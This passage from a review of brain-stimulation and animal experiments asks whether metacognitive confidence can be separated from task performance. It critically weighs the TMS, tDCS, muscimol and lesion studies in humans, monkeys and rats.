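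## Does brain stimulation in healthy people show the same?

Lesion studies compare people with brain damage to people without it, often years after the damage, when the brain may have reorganised. Brain stimulation largely avoids both problems. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), an experimenter holds a coil against a volunteer's head, and magnetic pulses from the coil induce an electric current in the cortex underneath. The volunteer can do the same task before and after the pulses, and the effect wears off too soon for the slow reorganisation that can happen around a tumour.

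Many experiments on self-monitoring use theta-burst stimulation, which delivers five bursts a second, each of three pulses 20 milliseconds apart. One site usually receives 100 bursts, which takes 20 seconds. In the motor cortex, where experimenters can measure the effect from the twitches of a hand muscle, this stimulation lowers excitability for up to 20 minutes. The pulses stop before the task begins, so their noise and the facial twitches they cause can't distract the volunteer during it.

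Stimulating the prefrontal cortex produces no twitch, so it is hard to check that a given volunteer's prefrontal cortex responded, and a null result may only mean that the pulses were too weak. Stimulation can also alter whole networks of connected regions, as Hobot (2023) points out in *Neural underpinnings of visual awareness investigated with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the tissue under the coil was responsible.

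### The dispute over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex

In 2010, Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues reported that theta-burst stimulation made 20 healthy people worse at monitoring their own vision. They stimulated the dorsolateral (upper outer) prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. A square and a diamond appeared on either side of a central cross for 33 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern. Volunteers said which shape was on which side and rated what they had seen as "clear" or "unclear". A staircase procedure held accuracy near 75%. Meta-d' fell relative to d' by 0.4 more after real stimulation than after a sham procedure. Since 75% accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 1.35, this is a loss of roughly 0.3 in M-ratio. In Fleming's lesion study, the prefrontal patients' M-ratio was 0.42 lower than that of healthy people.

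People needed less contrast after both real and sham stimulation, perhaps because of practice, so there was no sign that the real pulses harmed vision.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to repeat the result using software from Rounis's team, but made several changes. Volunteers now rated their confidence, choosing between a completely random guess and at least some confidence. The control group received real pulses to the top of the head, because people can easily tell a sham from dorsolateral stimulation, which often makes the face twitch and hurts a little. Volunteers who notice the difference may guess what the experimenters expect and rate accordingly.

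In their first experiment, Bor and colleagues stimulated 90 volunteers in five groups, each at a different site or pair of sites. They excluded 37 volunteers: 27 for a statistical reason explained below, 3 for low accuracy and 7 for problems with the stimulation. Among the remaining 53, no group differed significantly from the control group. The 12 people who received dorsolateral stimulation on both sides scored 0.06 higher than the 12 controls on the measure that had fallen by 0.4 in the original study. Accuracy and contrast didn't change.

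Groups of 12 are small, so the researchers ran a second experiment that tested the same people repeatedly. Of 27 volunteers, 17 gave usable data. Each received dorsolateral stimulation on the first day, and those whose score changed by 0.4 or more in either direction came back for control stimulation at the top of the head. Three people got worse by that much, four got better, and ten changed less. Nobody showed the expected pattern of getting worse after dorsolateral stimulation and not changing after the control.

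A real effect could easily have failed that test in any one person, though, because scores evidently vary a lot from one block of trials to the next. Six of the seven people who came back also changed by more than 0.4 after the control stimulation, which should have had no effect. The average change is more informative. The 17 changes that Bor and colleagues list have a mean of +0.07, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from them runs from about −0.22 to +0.35. A fall as large as the 0.35 that the original study found after real stimulation is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

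### Why a handful of ratings can decide the result

When Bor and colleagues put the 27 people excluded from the first experiment back in, the dorsolateral group now did significantly worse than the control group (one-sided p = 0.037). Much of the dispute is about which of the two analyses to believe.

They had excluded anyone with a hit rate or false-alarm rate below 0.05 or above 0.95, for either the answers or the ratings. They did this because the z function in the formula for d' is nearly a straight line for rates near the middle, but goes towards plus or minus infinity as a rate approaches 1 or 0.

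Suppose two volunteers each make 75 errors in a block of 300 trials. Carla is confident on 30 of her errors, a type 2 false-alarm rate of 0.40. If she had been confident on three more, the rate would have been 0.44, and z would have moved from −0.25 to −0.15. Dev is confident on only one error, a rate of 0.013. Three more would have raised the rate to 0.053 and moved z from −2.22 to −1.61. The same change of three ratings shifts Dev's z six times as far as Carla's. If Dev had been confident on no errors, z would have been minus infinity, and the analysis would have needed an arbitrary correction. Meta-d' comes from a more complicated fit, but it has the same problem when confident errors are rare.

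A few people like Dev can therefore dominate the average of a small group. In Bor's data, the extreme blocks added a cluster of very high scores, some far above the theoretical maximum, where meta-d' equals d'. In the original study, Rounis and colleagues had asked volunteers to use "clear" and "unclear" about equally often, which should have kept the rates away from the extremes. But 13 of the 20 still had at least one extreme block, so Bor's rule would have left only seven people.

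Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) defended the original finding in *On a failed attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. Maniscalco had helped run the 2010 experiment and develop meta-d'. Their computer simulations indicated that excluding people by Bor's rule does not reduce the rate of false positives, so they thought the exclusions discarded data for no benefit. They also argued that Bor's changes to the design had made a positive result less likely from the start. They combined the positive and negative results in a Bayesian analysis and concluded that stimulation probably had impaired self-monitoring.

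Bor's group replied in *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) that false positives had never been the main issue. They argued that a score that no longer measures insight should be left out of an analysis of insight, whatever its effect on the error rate. They also pointed out that the significant difference came more from an unexplained improvement in the control group (+0.45) than from a decline in the dorsolateral group (−0.29), and that it would not have been significant with a two-sided test or a correction for multiple comparisons.

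The best argument from Bor's group is that the effect depends on how meta-d' is estimated from the ratings. The significant result came from a method that minimises squared errors. When Bor's group included everybody and used two other methods, the p-values were 0.66 and 0.65. Since the effect also depends on the people with the least reliable scores, it is a poor replication.

Ruby's group has a good point about statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. Their simulations put it at only 0.31 in the original study, and at 0.41 and 0.31 in Bor's two experiments after the exclusions. The exclusions had raised power in the first experiment and lowered it in the second, so they didn't simply weaken the test. But if those estimates are about right, both of Bor's experiments would miss a real effect about 41% of the time (0.59 × 0.69), so two null results are not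 very surprising whether or not the effect is real. Low power also counts against the original finding, because small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the size of the effect. Neither side's data can settle whether a modest effect exists, and Bor's group itself called for a larger experiment.

### Aiming the coil with brain scans

Both teams located the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex by measuring five centimetres forward from the spot where stimulation made the hand twitch. Heads and brains differ, so the coil may have been over somewhat different tissue in different people. In *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020) used each volunteer's brain scan to guide the coil to a site in the middle of the left lateral prefrontal cortex. On another occasion, they stimulated the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, as a control.

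Volunteers saw a face for 17 milliseconds, said whether it was upright or upside down, and rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-point scale. At the contrast closest to each person's threshold, prefrontal stimulation lowered both AUROC2 (p = 0.027, effect size 0.44) and meta-d' (p = 0.046) in the 28 people tested. The difference between meta-d' and d', which accounts for performance, also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.094).

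This experiment gives better evidence than the earlier ones that stimulation spared performance, because it had no staircase. The faces appeared at six fixed contrasts, and d' didn't change detectably at any of them. This is the clearest sign in healthy people that stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex can affect self-monitoring without changing performance, but the evidence is not strong because the p-values are so close to 0.05.

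Lapate's result also differs from the original finding in some details. Rounis and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to shapes they had identified correctly, whereas after Lapate's stimulation people gave higher ratings to faces they had got wrong. Either change would make the ratings less informative. When volunteers judged whether the faces were happy or fearful, prefrontal stimulation had no detectable effect on self-monitoring.

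Martin, Lane and Hsu, a team in Taipei, then used the squares and diamonds again. They preregistered their exclusion rules and analysis, and set out their plan in a registered-report protocol, *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (2022), to fix the design before the results were known. *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness* (2023) reports the experiment. Each volunteer had three sessions a week apart, with stimulation on both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex or the somatosensory cortex. The team used brain scans to aim the coil. The pandemic and a shortage of money kept the sample below the planned size. The analysis included 21 of the 33 people who finished, mainly because many of the others had not reached 60% accuracy.

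On the original task, dorsolateral stimulation did not reduce metacognitive efficiency. The data were about eight times as likely if there was no impairment as if there was one, which is moderate evidence that there was none. The same people also did a version with Kanizsa figures, in which discs with a wedge cut out create the illusion of a square or diamond. After excluding one outlier, Martin and colleagues found that dorsolateral stimulation did lower metacognitive efficiency on this version, with an effect size of 0.42.

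They suggest that the dorsolateral cortex supplies expectations, which matter more when the shape isn't really there. The result is too weak to support much theory. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The data were only about twice as likely with an impairment as without one.

The null result on the real shapes is also open to question, because the stimulation may have been too weak. The team adjusted the strength of the pulses for the distance between scalp and brain, and because the dorsolateral cortex lies close to the surface, it received only about half the intensity of the control site. But it would be odd for pulses that were too weak to affect the results for the illusory shapes, which volunteers saw in the same session. Another possibility is that volunteers already had too little insight for stimulation to reduce it much. Their M-ratio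 was below 0.7 even without prefrontal stimulation, perhaps because they were concentrating on getting the difficult shapes right.

### Stimulation that improves self-monitoring

Several experiments have found that theta-burst stimulation of the anterior prefrontal cortex improves metacognition. If the stimulation suppresses the cortex, it should instead mimic a mild version of the damage in Fleming's patients. In *Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation to the left anterior medial prefrontal cortex*, Hobot, Skóra and colleagues (2023) stimulated the inner surface of this region before a visual identification task. Compared with sham stimulation, it raised metacognitive efficiency without significantly changing identification performance. People gave lower visibility ratings when they were wrong, so their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better. A different pattern of bursts, which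 researchers usually expect to excite the cortex, had no such effect.

Hobot's thesis also describes a 2016 experiment by Rahnev and colleagues in which theta-burst stimulation of either the right anterior prefrontal cortex or the right dorsolateral cortex improved self-monitoring without changing average confidence. In the 2010 study, stimulating the dorsolateral cortex had made self-monitoring worse.

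In *Distinguishing the roles of dorsolateral and anterior PFC in visual metacognition*, Shekhar (2021) gives a possible explanation, based on work with Rahnev first published in 2018. Shekhar and Rahnev delivered the pulses during the task, while volunteers were judging their confidence. Dorsolateral pulses lowered confidence. Anterior pulses raised metacognitive ability, but only in the second half of each block of trials. Shekhar proposes that the dorsolateral cortex reads out the strength of the sensory evidence and passes it to the anterior cortex, which makes the confidence judgement and may mix in information unrelated to what the person saw. A model based on this proposal reproduced the results.

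On this account, disturbing the anterior cortex could improve confidence judgements by keeping irrelevant information out. A lesion there should then also help, or at least do no harm, but Fleming's patients had about half the normal M-ratio on the dot task. The results may differ because a lesion destroys the machinery that makes the judgement, whereas a few pulses only disturb one of its inputs. It may also be that the pulses don't suppress the anterior cortex in the way they suppress the motor cortex. An improvement confined to the second half of each block could also be a chance finding, since nothing in the basic idea obviously predicts it.

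Electrical stimulation has also improved metacognition. *Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* (2021) examined choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. These choices have no right answer, so the researchers tested whether people were less confident when they valued the two options similarly. A weak alternating current over the frontal pole, the very front of the brain, made confidence follow the difference in value more closely and left average confidence unchanged. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025) also found that such a current changed how well confidence tracked the difficulty of reward choices.

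These findings support some role for the anterior prefrontal cortex in self-monitoring, but they don't fit the simple idea that self-monitoring happens there and stops when the region is suppressed.

### Changing confidence without changing insight

Three recent experiments measured both bias and sensitivity. Two used transcranial direct current stimulation, in which electrodes on the head pass a weak current (one or two milliamps), usually to make the cortex under the positive electrode more excitable. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, targeted the upper part of the prefrontal cortex near the midline. Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, targeted the part just above the eyes. In both, volunteers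 chose which of two displays had more dots and then rated their confidence. The third experiment, by Tarasi, Pasini and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, used theta-burst stimulation of the right parietal cortex and a different visual task.

| | Mattes and Soutschek | Saccenti and colleagues | Tarasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
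| Site | Dorsomedial prefrontal | Orbitofrontal | Right parietal |
| People | 35 | 20 | 44 real, 44 sham |
| Task performance | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Confidence | Lower | Higher | Less influenced by expectations |
| Meta-d' with sham | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Meta-d' with real stimulation | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.17 |

Mattes and Soutschek found a clear but small drop in confidence (p = 0.004). They found no significant change in meta-d' or M-ratio, and concluded that bias and sensitivity depend on at least partly different mechanisms. The evidence that bias changed is stronger than the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Each person did only 96 trials per condition. M-ratio averaged 0.44 under sham stimulation and 0.53 under real stimulation, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.23. A large drop in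 M-ratio is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise.

Saccenti and colleagues report that stimulation made people more confident but made their confidence less informative about whether they were right, as measured by meta-d'. The rise in confidence probably didn't lower meta-d' as a statistical side effect, since Rahnev found that raising everyone's ratings tends to increase the score slightly. Worse performance didn't lower it either, because accuracy was 70.2% with the current and 69.2% without it, even though task difficulty wasn't adjusted to hold accuracy steady.

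However, the fall in meta-d' was only just significant (p = 0.048) in a sample of 20. The team estimated meta-d' separately for four levels of difficulty, with 60 trials for each estimate, and people were right only about 54% of the time on the hardest level. Estimates of meta-d' are very noisy under those conditions. It is also uncertain which part of the brain produced the effect. The positive electrode was on the left of the forehead and the negative one on the right, so the current could have excited one side, suppressed the other, or reached neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex.

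The parietal experiment was the largest of the three, and its effect was more specific than a change in overall confidence. Volunteers looked for faint grey circles in a checkerboard. Before each trial, a cue gave the chance of circles as 33%, 50% or 67%. In an earlier experiment with 75 people, Tarasi's team had found that people were more willing to report circles when they expected them, and more confident in answers that agreed with the cue than in answers that contradicted it. The cue did not change how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

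After theta-burst stimulation, the cue's influence on confidence fell from 1.56 to 1.16 on the team's index, but only from 1.60 to 1.44 after the sham. Stimulation did not detectably change the cue's influence on the answers. People apparently kept using their expectations to decide what they had seen, but relied on them less to judge how sure they were. If this holds up, it is evidence that answers and confidence can draw on the same information through partly different processes. We would still learn little about insight, because meta-d' didn't change reliably in either group.

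Tarasi and colleagues found a clear difference between real and sham stimulation in a statistical model of the whole group. But when they calculated a change for each person and compared the groups, the total effect was not significant, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.56.

In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (2015), Fleming and colleagues gave single magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. People were more confident in their answers when the pulse was on the side of the brain that prepared the chosen response than when it was on the other side. Their metacognitive efficiency was also higher, as Hobot notes, but their accuracy didn't change. The effect on confidence was similar whether the pulse came before the visual judgement or just after it.

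A pulse that comes after the answer can't make the answer worse, so the spared accuracy in those trials is expected. But the change in confidence means that confidence wasn't yet settled when the person answered, and that signals about the movement, as well as about the picture, help to shape it.

### How much the experiments establish

There is fairly good evidence, from more than one laboratory, method and brain site, that stimulation can change confidence without detectably changing accuracy. But it mostly shows that performance can be separated from bias in confidence, not from insight into one's own accuracy.

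The evidence on sensitivity is much less settled. Lapate's result and the Taipei experiment's results with illusory shapes suggest that stimulating the dorsolateral or lateral prefrontal cortex reduces sensitivity. Bor's experiments and the Taipei results with real shapes suggest no effect, and Rahnev's 2016 experiment suggests a gain. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) found that magnetic stimulation of a similar region in monkeys weakened the link between confidence and accuracy without affecting performance. This makes a loss in humans more plausible, but a reliable human result is still needed.

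There doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis of theta-burst stimulation's effects on self-monitoring. Ngetich, Zhou and colleagues (2020) reviewed 25 studies of dorsolateral stimulation and cognition in general in *Assessing the Effects of Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation*, and judged them too varied to combine. The experiments on confidence differ at least as much in their site, dose, control, rating scale and scoring of insight. With so many options, some positive results would occur by chance, and they would be easier to publish than null ones. The preregistered Taipei experiment is the closest to a registered replication, and it found no effect with the original task.

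A better test would guide the coil with brain scans, give volunteers more than two levels of confidence, and include both sham and real control stimulation, as Bor's group suggested. It would also need more people. The effects in Lapate's and Martin's experiments were about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment that tests everyone in both conditions needs about 50 people with usable data to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Lapate had 28, which gives a chance only slightly better than even, and Martin had 21. If the published effects are exaggerated, as effects from small studies often are, 50 would be too few.

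Even a clear effect of stimulation would not test the strongest claim about separability, because stimulation only slightly raises or lowers self-monitoring for a few minutes. The largest reported loss, in the 2010 study, would still have left people with much of their insight.

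## What do experiments on monkeys and rats add?

Experimenters can switch off a small region of an animal's brain and test the animal within the hour. They usually use muscimol, a drug that imitates the brain's main inhibitory chemical and stops nearby nerve cells from firing. It acts only within a few millimetres of the injection, according to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance*, whereas a magnetic pulse through the skull can disturb a whole network. The effect is temporary, as with magnetic stimulation, so the same animal can do the task with the region working and with it switched off. The experimenters can later examine the brain to check where the drug went.

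An animal can't rate its confidence from 1 to 6, so researchers use tasks in which its confidence affects its reward. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes several of these. In an opt-out task, the animal can decline a difficult trial and take a smaller but certain reward. However, an inattentive or cautious animal will also opt out more. In 2013, Komura and colleagues silenced the pulvinar, a region deep in the monkey brain. The monkeys opted out more often but categorised what they saw as well as before. They might have lost confidence, or only become less willing to take risks.

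Wagering tasks avoid part of this problem because the animal answers first and then stakes something on the answer. It may choose between a high and a low bet, or decide how long to wait for a reward that comes only if it was right. Each trial can therefore yield both an answer and a measure of confidence.

### Rats that wait for their reward

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained ten rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which odour was stronger. The mixtures ranged from 80:20, which was easy, to 50:50, where the rat could only guess. If the rat was right, a drop of water arrived after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it was wrong, nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to give up and start a new trial. On a small share of correct trials, the experimenters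 withheld the water to measure how long the rat would wait.

A confident rat should wait longer, and Lak and colleagues worked out how much longer. As the seconds pass without water, it becomes more likely that the answer was wrong. The rat should leave when its chance of getting water in the next moment falls below the rate at which it would earn water by moving on. If C is its confidence, τ is the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds) and κ is its average rate of reward over the session, the best waiting time is

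$$t = \tau \ln\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

For example, if κτ is 0.1, a rat that is 90% sure should wait about 6.6 seconds, and a rat that is 60% sure should wait about 3.9 seconds.

The model also predicts that as the mixture gets easier, waits should get longer after correct answers but shorter after errors. When a rat gets an easy mixture wrong, its impression usually fell only just on the wrong side of the boundary, so it should have little confidence. The rats' average waits showed both patterns. If the rats had simply waited longer for clearer odours, their waits would have shown only the first.

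The team then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, in four rats. The rats sorted the odours as accurately as on control days. No staircase was holding their accuracy steady, so this shows that they could still judge odours. Their average wait hardly changed, but they now waited less after correct answers and more after errors, which made their waits a poorer guide to which answers were right. A score based on the same kind of curve as AUROC2 fell in all four rats.

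Lak and colleagues had operated on nine rats, but in five of them some of the injection tubes had missed the target, and these five served as a control. In three, the tubes were too far to the side, and muscimol changed neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two, the drug also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and accuracy fell. The odour task could therefore detect a loss of accuracy in as few as two animals, which makes the lack of such a loss in the main group more convincing.

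### Monkeys that bet on their memories

Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, used bets to study memory in two macaques. A monkey saw four pictures in sequence and, a few seconds later, a test picture beside a symbol that meant "not seen". It moved a joystick towards the picture or the symbol to report whether the test picture was one of the four. It got no feedback, and after at least four more seconds it chose a high or a low bet.

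After a high bet, one of the monkeys received 0.8 ml of liquid if its answer was correct, and no liquid and a ten-second pause if it was wrong. After a low bet, it received 0.6 ml if correct and 0.5 ml if wrong. Ignoring the pause, a high bet yielded more liquid on average only if the monkey's chance of being right was above about 71%.

Brain scans showed two sites that were more active before high bets than before low ones. A site in area 9, on the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, showed this difference when the test picture was one of the first three. The paper calls these memories "remote", although they were only seconds old. A site in area 6, further back, showed it for the last picture, the "recent" memory. The team then injected muscimol into both sides of the brain, in nine sessions for each site, and salt water in another eight. The monkeys typically did 60 trials before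 each injection and 60 after.

Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets match their accuracy less well for the first three pictures (p = 0.001), and silencing area 6 did the same for the last picture (p = 0.046). Salt water had no such effect, and recognition d' didn't change detectably in any condition.

The same group later silenced area 10, the frontopolar cortex at the very front of the brain. The University of Tokyo's *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018) reports that the monkeys then bet poorly on pictures they had never seen, though they could still tell that those pictures were new. They bet normally on pictures they had seen.

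| Silenced site | Bets on first three pictures | Bets on last picture | Bets on new pictures | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 9 | Worse | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Area 6 | No clear change | Worse | No clear change | No clear change |
| Area 10 | No clear change | No clear change | Worse | No clear change |

Miyamoto and colleagues describe the 2017 result as a double dissociation, and it is one between two kinds of monitoring. A double dissociation between monitoring and memory would also require a site where muscimol harmed recognition but not M-ratio, and the team didn't look for one. Each site therefore shows only a single dissociation between monitoring and memory.

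These single dissociations are still stronger evidence than most. If the bets had suffered only because judging an answer is harder than giving it, the more fragile kind of bet should have suffered more at both sites, but it didn't. The results could also be explained by memory storage, though. The bet came seconds after the answer, so the monkey had to retain some impression of how strong its memory had been, and a region that stored this impression would give the same results as a region that evaluated it.

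The small amount of data is another reason for caution. Only half of the 60 trials used a picture from the list, so the last picture probably came up seven or eight times before each injection and as often after it. Scores based on so few trials are very noisy, and the result for area 6 only just reached significance. The analysis also treated each session as a separate observation, although there were only two monkeys. However, the difference between the sites was still significant when the team subtracted d' from meta-d' (p = 0.039).

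Miyamoto goes too far in saying, in the University of Tokyo's *Macaque brains judge confidence of own memory* (2017), that monkeys have "a neural circuit specializing in metamemory for introspection". Area 9 may be unnecessary for recognising a picture, but earlier lesion studies had found that monkeys without its lateral part do badly on a task in which they must keep track of their own previous choices.

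Area 10 roughly corresponds to the region damaged in Fleming's patients, who could still judge their memory for words normally. The patients' results may differ from the monkeys' because the tasks were different. The patients always saw a studied word beside a new one, so they could base their confidence on how well they remembered the studied word. The monkeys sometimes had to judge a new picture by itself.

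### Response time instead of a bet

*Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) examined the effects of permanent brain damage. Surgeons had removed the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex from three macaques and the orbitofrontal cortex from three others, and seven more had no operation. A monkey touched a cross on a screen, then a blue square, and then had to choose which of two crosses was in the original position. One version of the task varied the delay, and the other varied the distance between the two crosses. Kwok and colleagues inferred confidence from speed rather than from bets or waiting, counting an answer as confident if it was faster than that monkey's median.

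The dorsolateral group had a lower M-ratio than the healthy monkeys when the distance varied (p = 0.034, one-sided), but not when the delay varied. The orbitofrontal group's M-ratio was normal in both versions.

The evidence for a dissociation has two weaknesses. First, the difference in accuracy among the three groups on the distance version only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), so performance may not have been spared. Second, the measure of metacognition, M-ratio, barely worked on that version, even in healthy monkeys. Kwok and colleagues compared each monkey's M-ratio with 1,000 scores from randomly shuffled data. Only two of the six healthy monkeys that completed the distance version exceeded 95% of the shuffled scores. One of the dorsolateral monkeys exceeded 83%, which was as good as or better than three of the healthy monkeys.

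It is also unclear whether response time measures metacognition. Quick answers tend to be right, but an animal could answer quickly when the evidence is clear without assessing its answer at all. In Miyamoto's experiment, the monkeys took about as long to answer before high bets as before low ones, so healthy animals' bets can differ even when their response times are similar.

### A pulse during the judgement

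*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, by Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), again used waiting times. Two macaques judged which of two pictures was sharper, then kept a hand on their choice for as long as they were willing to wait. They got water if they chose correctly and held on for a hidden target time, which varied between about 5 and 11 seconds. On each trial, the team gave a single magnetic pulse to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared or 100 milliseconds after the answer. On sham days, they turned the coil 90 degrees, which kept the sound and vibration the same.

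Pulses during the judgement lowered M-ratio in both monkeys (p = 0.002 and 0.013), while pulses after the answer had no detectable effect on it. With the pulses during the judgement, a larger share of the answers the monkeys gave up on were correct and so worth a longer wait. Neither kind of pulse detectably changed accuracy.

The early pulse is more informative because it arrived while the monkey was still deciding and could have harmed the answer. The team used a staircase, so any harm should appear as a difference in the sharpness each monkey needed. One monkey showed no sign of a change after early pulses (p = 0.80), but the p-value for the other was 0.07.

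After the early pulses, the monkeys also began to wait longer when they had answered quickly, a link that was not significant on sham days. Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had partly lost access to their own certainty and used their speed as a cue instead. But the correlation was only −0.195, so response time accounted for about 4% of the variation in waiting. The explanation also does not fit well with the lesion study, which shares two authors, because that study counted a fast answer as confidence itself, not as a cue that monkeys rely on when their self-monitoring is impaired.

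### Why the orbitofrontal results differ

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted rats' confidence reports, but removing it had no visible effect on monkeys' self-monitoring. One of two explanations Kwok and colleagues offer is that the region may matter only for perception, since the rats judged odours while the monkeys judged memories. Research on single neurons gives this limited support at best. Masset, Ott and colleagues argue in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that the rat region represents confidence whichever sense the evidence comes from, but this doesn't address memory.

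The other explanation is more plausible. Lak's rats had to decide how much time to invest in an answer, while Kwok's monkeys only had to answer. The orbitofrontal cortex helps both rats and monkeys weigh rewards. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, two monkeys chose the less valuable of two options more often when part of the region was silenced and the values were close. The region may therefore be necessary for acting on confidence but not for whatever makes correct answers faster.

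The kind of damage could matter too. The monkeys did the task an average of 22 months after surgery, long enough for other regions to take over, whereas the rats were tested under muscimol, with no time for this to happen. Temporarily silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys while they wait or bet on their answers would help explain the difference in results. If their bets stayed accurate, the species would probably differ, and if not, the difference would come from the tasks or the timing of the damage.

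### Do bets and waits measure self-monitoring?

A sceptic could accept all these results but doubt that they concern self-monitoring. The drugs and lesions may instead have changed how patient the animals were, how much they expected a reward, or how well they used a cue learned in training.

Loss of patience doesn't fit Lak's results well, because it should have shortened all the waits, but the rats waited longer after errors. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, show what a change in patience looks like. Their rats judged whether a striped patch hidden in noise was horizontal or vertical, then waited for a possible reward. The team used a virus to make cells in one of two brain regions respond to a drug that silences them. Silencing the basolateral amygdala shortened waits by 4.6 seconds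 on average, whether the patch was clear or not. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline of the frontal lobe, made waits depend very little on how clear the patch was. Neither changed accuracy detectably. Silencing the cingulate also lengthened waits by 3.5 seconds on average, though, so its effect wasn't limited to the link between waiting and clarity.

An animal that could no longer adjust its timing to things it had to infer would behave much like Lak's rats, even if it still knew which answers were doubtful. This subtler version of the objection is harder to dismiss because the orbitofrontal cortex has a known role in waiting. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* found that stimulating the region's serotonin inputs makes mice wait longer for rewards. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent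 timing under ambiguity*, silencing the region in eight mice stopped them from adjusting the timing of their responses to how likely a beep was.

The animals got the full reward only for correct answers, so they needed some estimate of whether they were right to predict it accurately. Reward expectation therefore isn't really an alternative to confidence in these tasks. It is hard to tell, though, whether an intervention damaged that estimate or only the animal's use of it. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together, in regions that handle perception, and then passes the confidence on to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, muscimol stopped confidence from influencing waiting, while the monitoring continued elsewhere in the brain.

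Miyamoto's experiments deal with this better, because each injection affected betting on one kind of picture and largely spared betting on the others. A monkey that had lost interest in rewards, or could no longer turn confidence into bets, should have bet badly on every kind.

Because the training is so long, there is a serious concern that the animals rely on learned cues. Miyamoto's monkeys took five months to learn the betting task and got a reward at the end of each successful trial. They could have learned, for example, that slow answers or answers about certain kinds of picture tend to be wrong. But their bets didn't depend on their response times, and the team scored the bets on earlier, last and new pictures separately, so knowing which kind was easier could not have raised the scores. Lak's rats waited longer after correct answers than after errors on the same mixture, which they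 could not have done just by learning which mixtures were hard.

Stolyarova's rats are a more doubtful case of metacognition. They waited longer after quick answers, and after errors they waited longer when the patch was clearer, whereas Lak's model predicts shorter waits. But at any given clarity, they waited longer when they were right than when they were wrong. Subias and colleagues also argue that people may rely on external cues to judge what they know, so it would be unfair to rule out metacognition in an animal just for doing the same.

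An animal whose bets distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones is monitoring its performance in the sense that matters for separability, whether or not it is aware of doing so. None of these experiments can settle whether it is aware. Some philosophers object that an animal can be uncertain without knowing that it is uncertain. For example, it might bet low simply because doubt makes it anxious.

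Taken at face value, the animal work supports the claim that some brain tissue contributes to confidence reports but not to the answers themselves better than the human work does. It is less useful for judging whether performance would survive without any self-monitoring, because Cai's monkeys had M-ratios above zero even after the early pulses, so they kept some metacognitive ability. Accuracy was also preserved partly because of how the tasks were designed, since a rat that waits badly gets less water but is not scored as less accurate.

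Stolyarova's experiment also reversed the rule, so that the patch that had meant "left" now meant "right". Rats with no brain region silenced learned the new rule better when they had been more confident. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex removed this advantage, which suggests that poor monitoring can eventually reduce performance. But silencing the amygdala also removed it, even though how long those rats waited still depended on how clear the patch was, so poor monitoring can't be the only explanation for the lost advantage.

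## Do people have one self-monitoring ability or several?

Fleming's patients with anterior prefrontal damage were poor at judging their own perception but normal at judging their memory. In Miyamoto's monkeys, each injection disrupted bets on only one kind of picture. People may therefore have separate abilities for monitoring what they see, remember and know, rather than a single self-monitoring ability. Psychologists call an ability domain-general if it serves many kinds of task and domain-specific if it serves only one.

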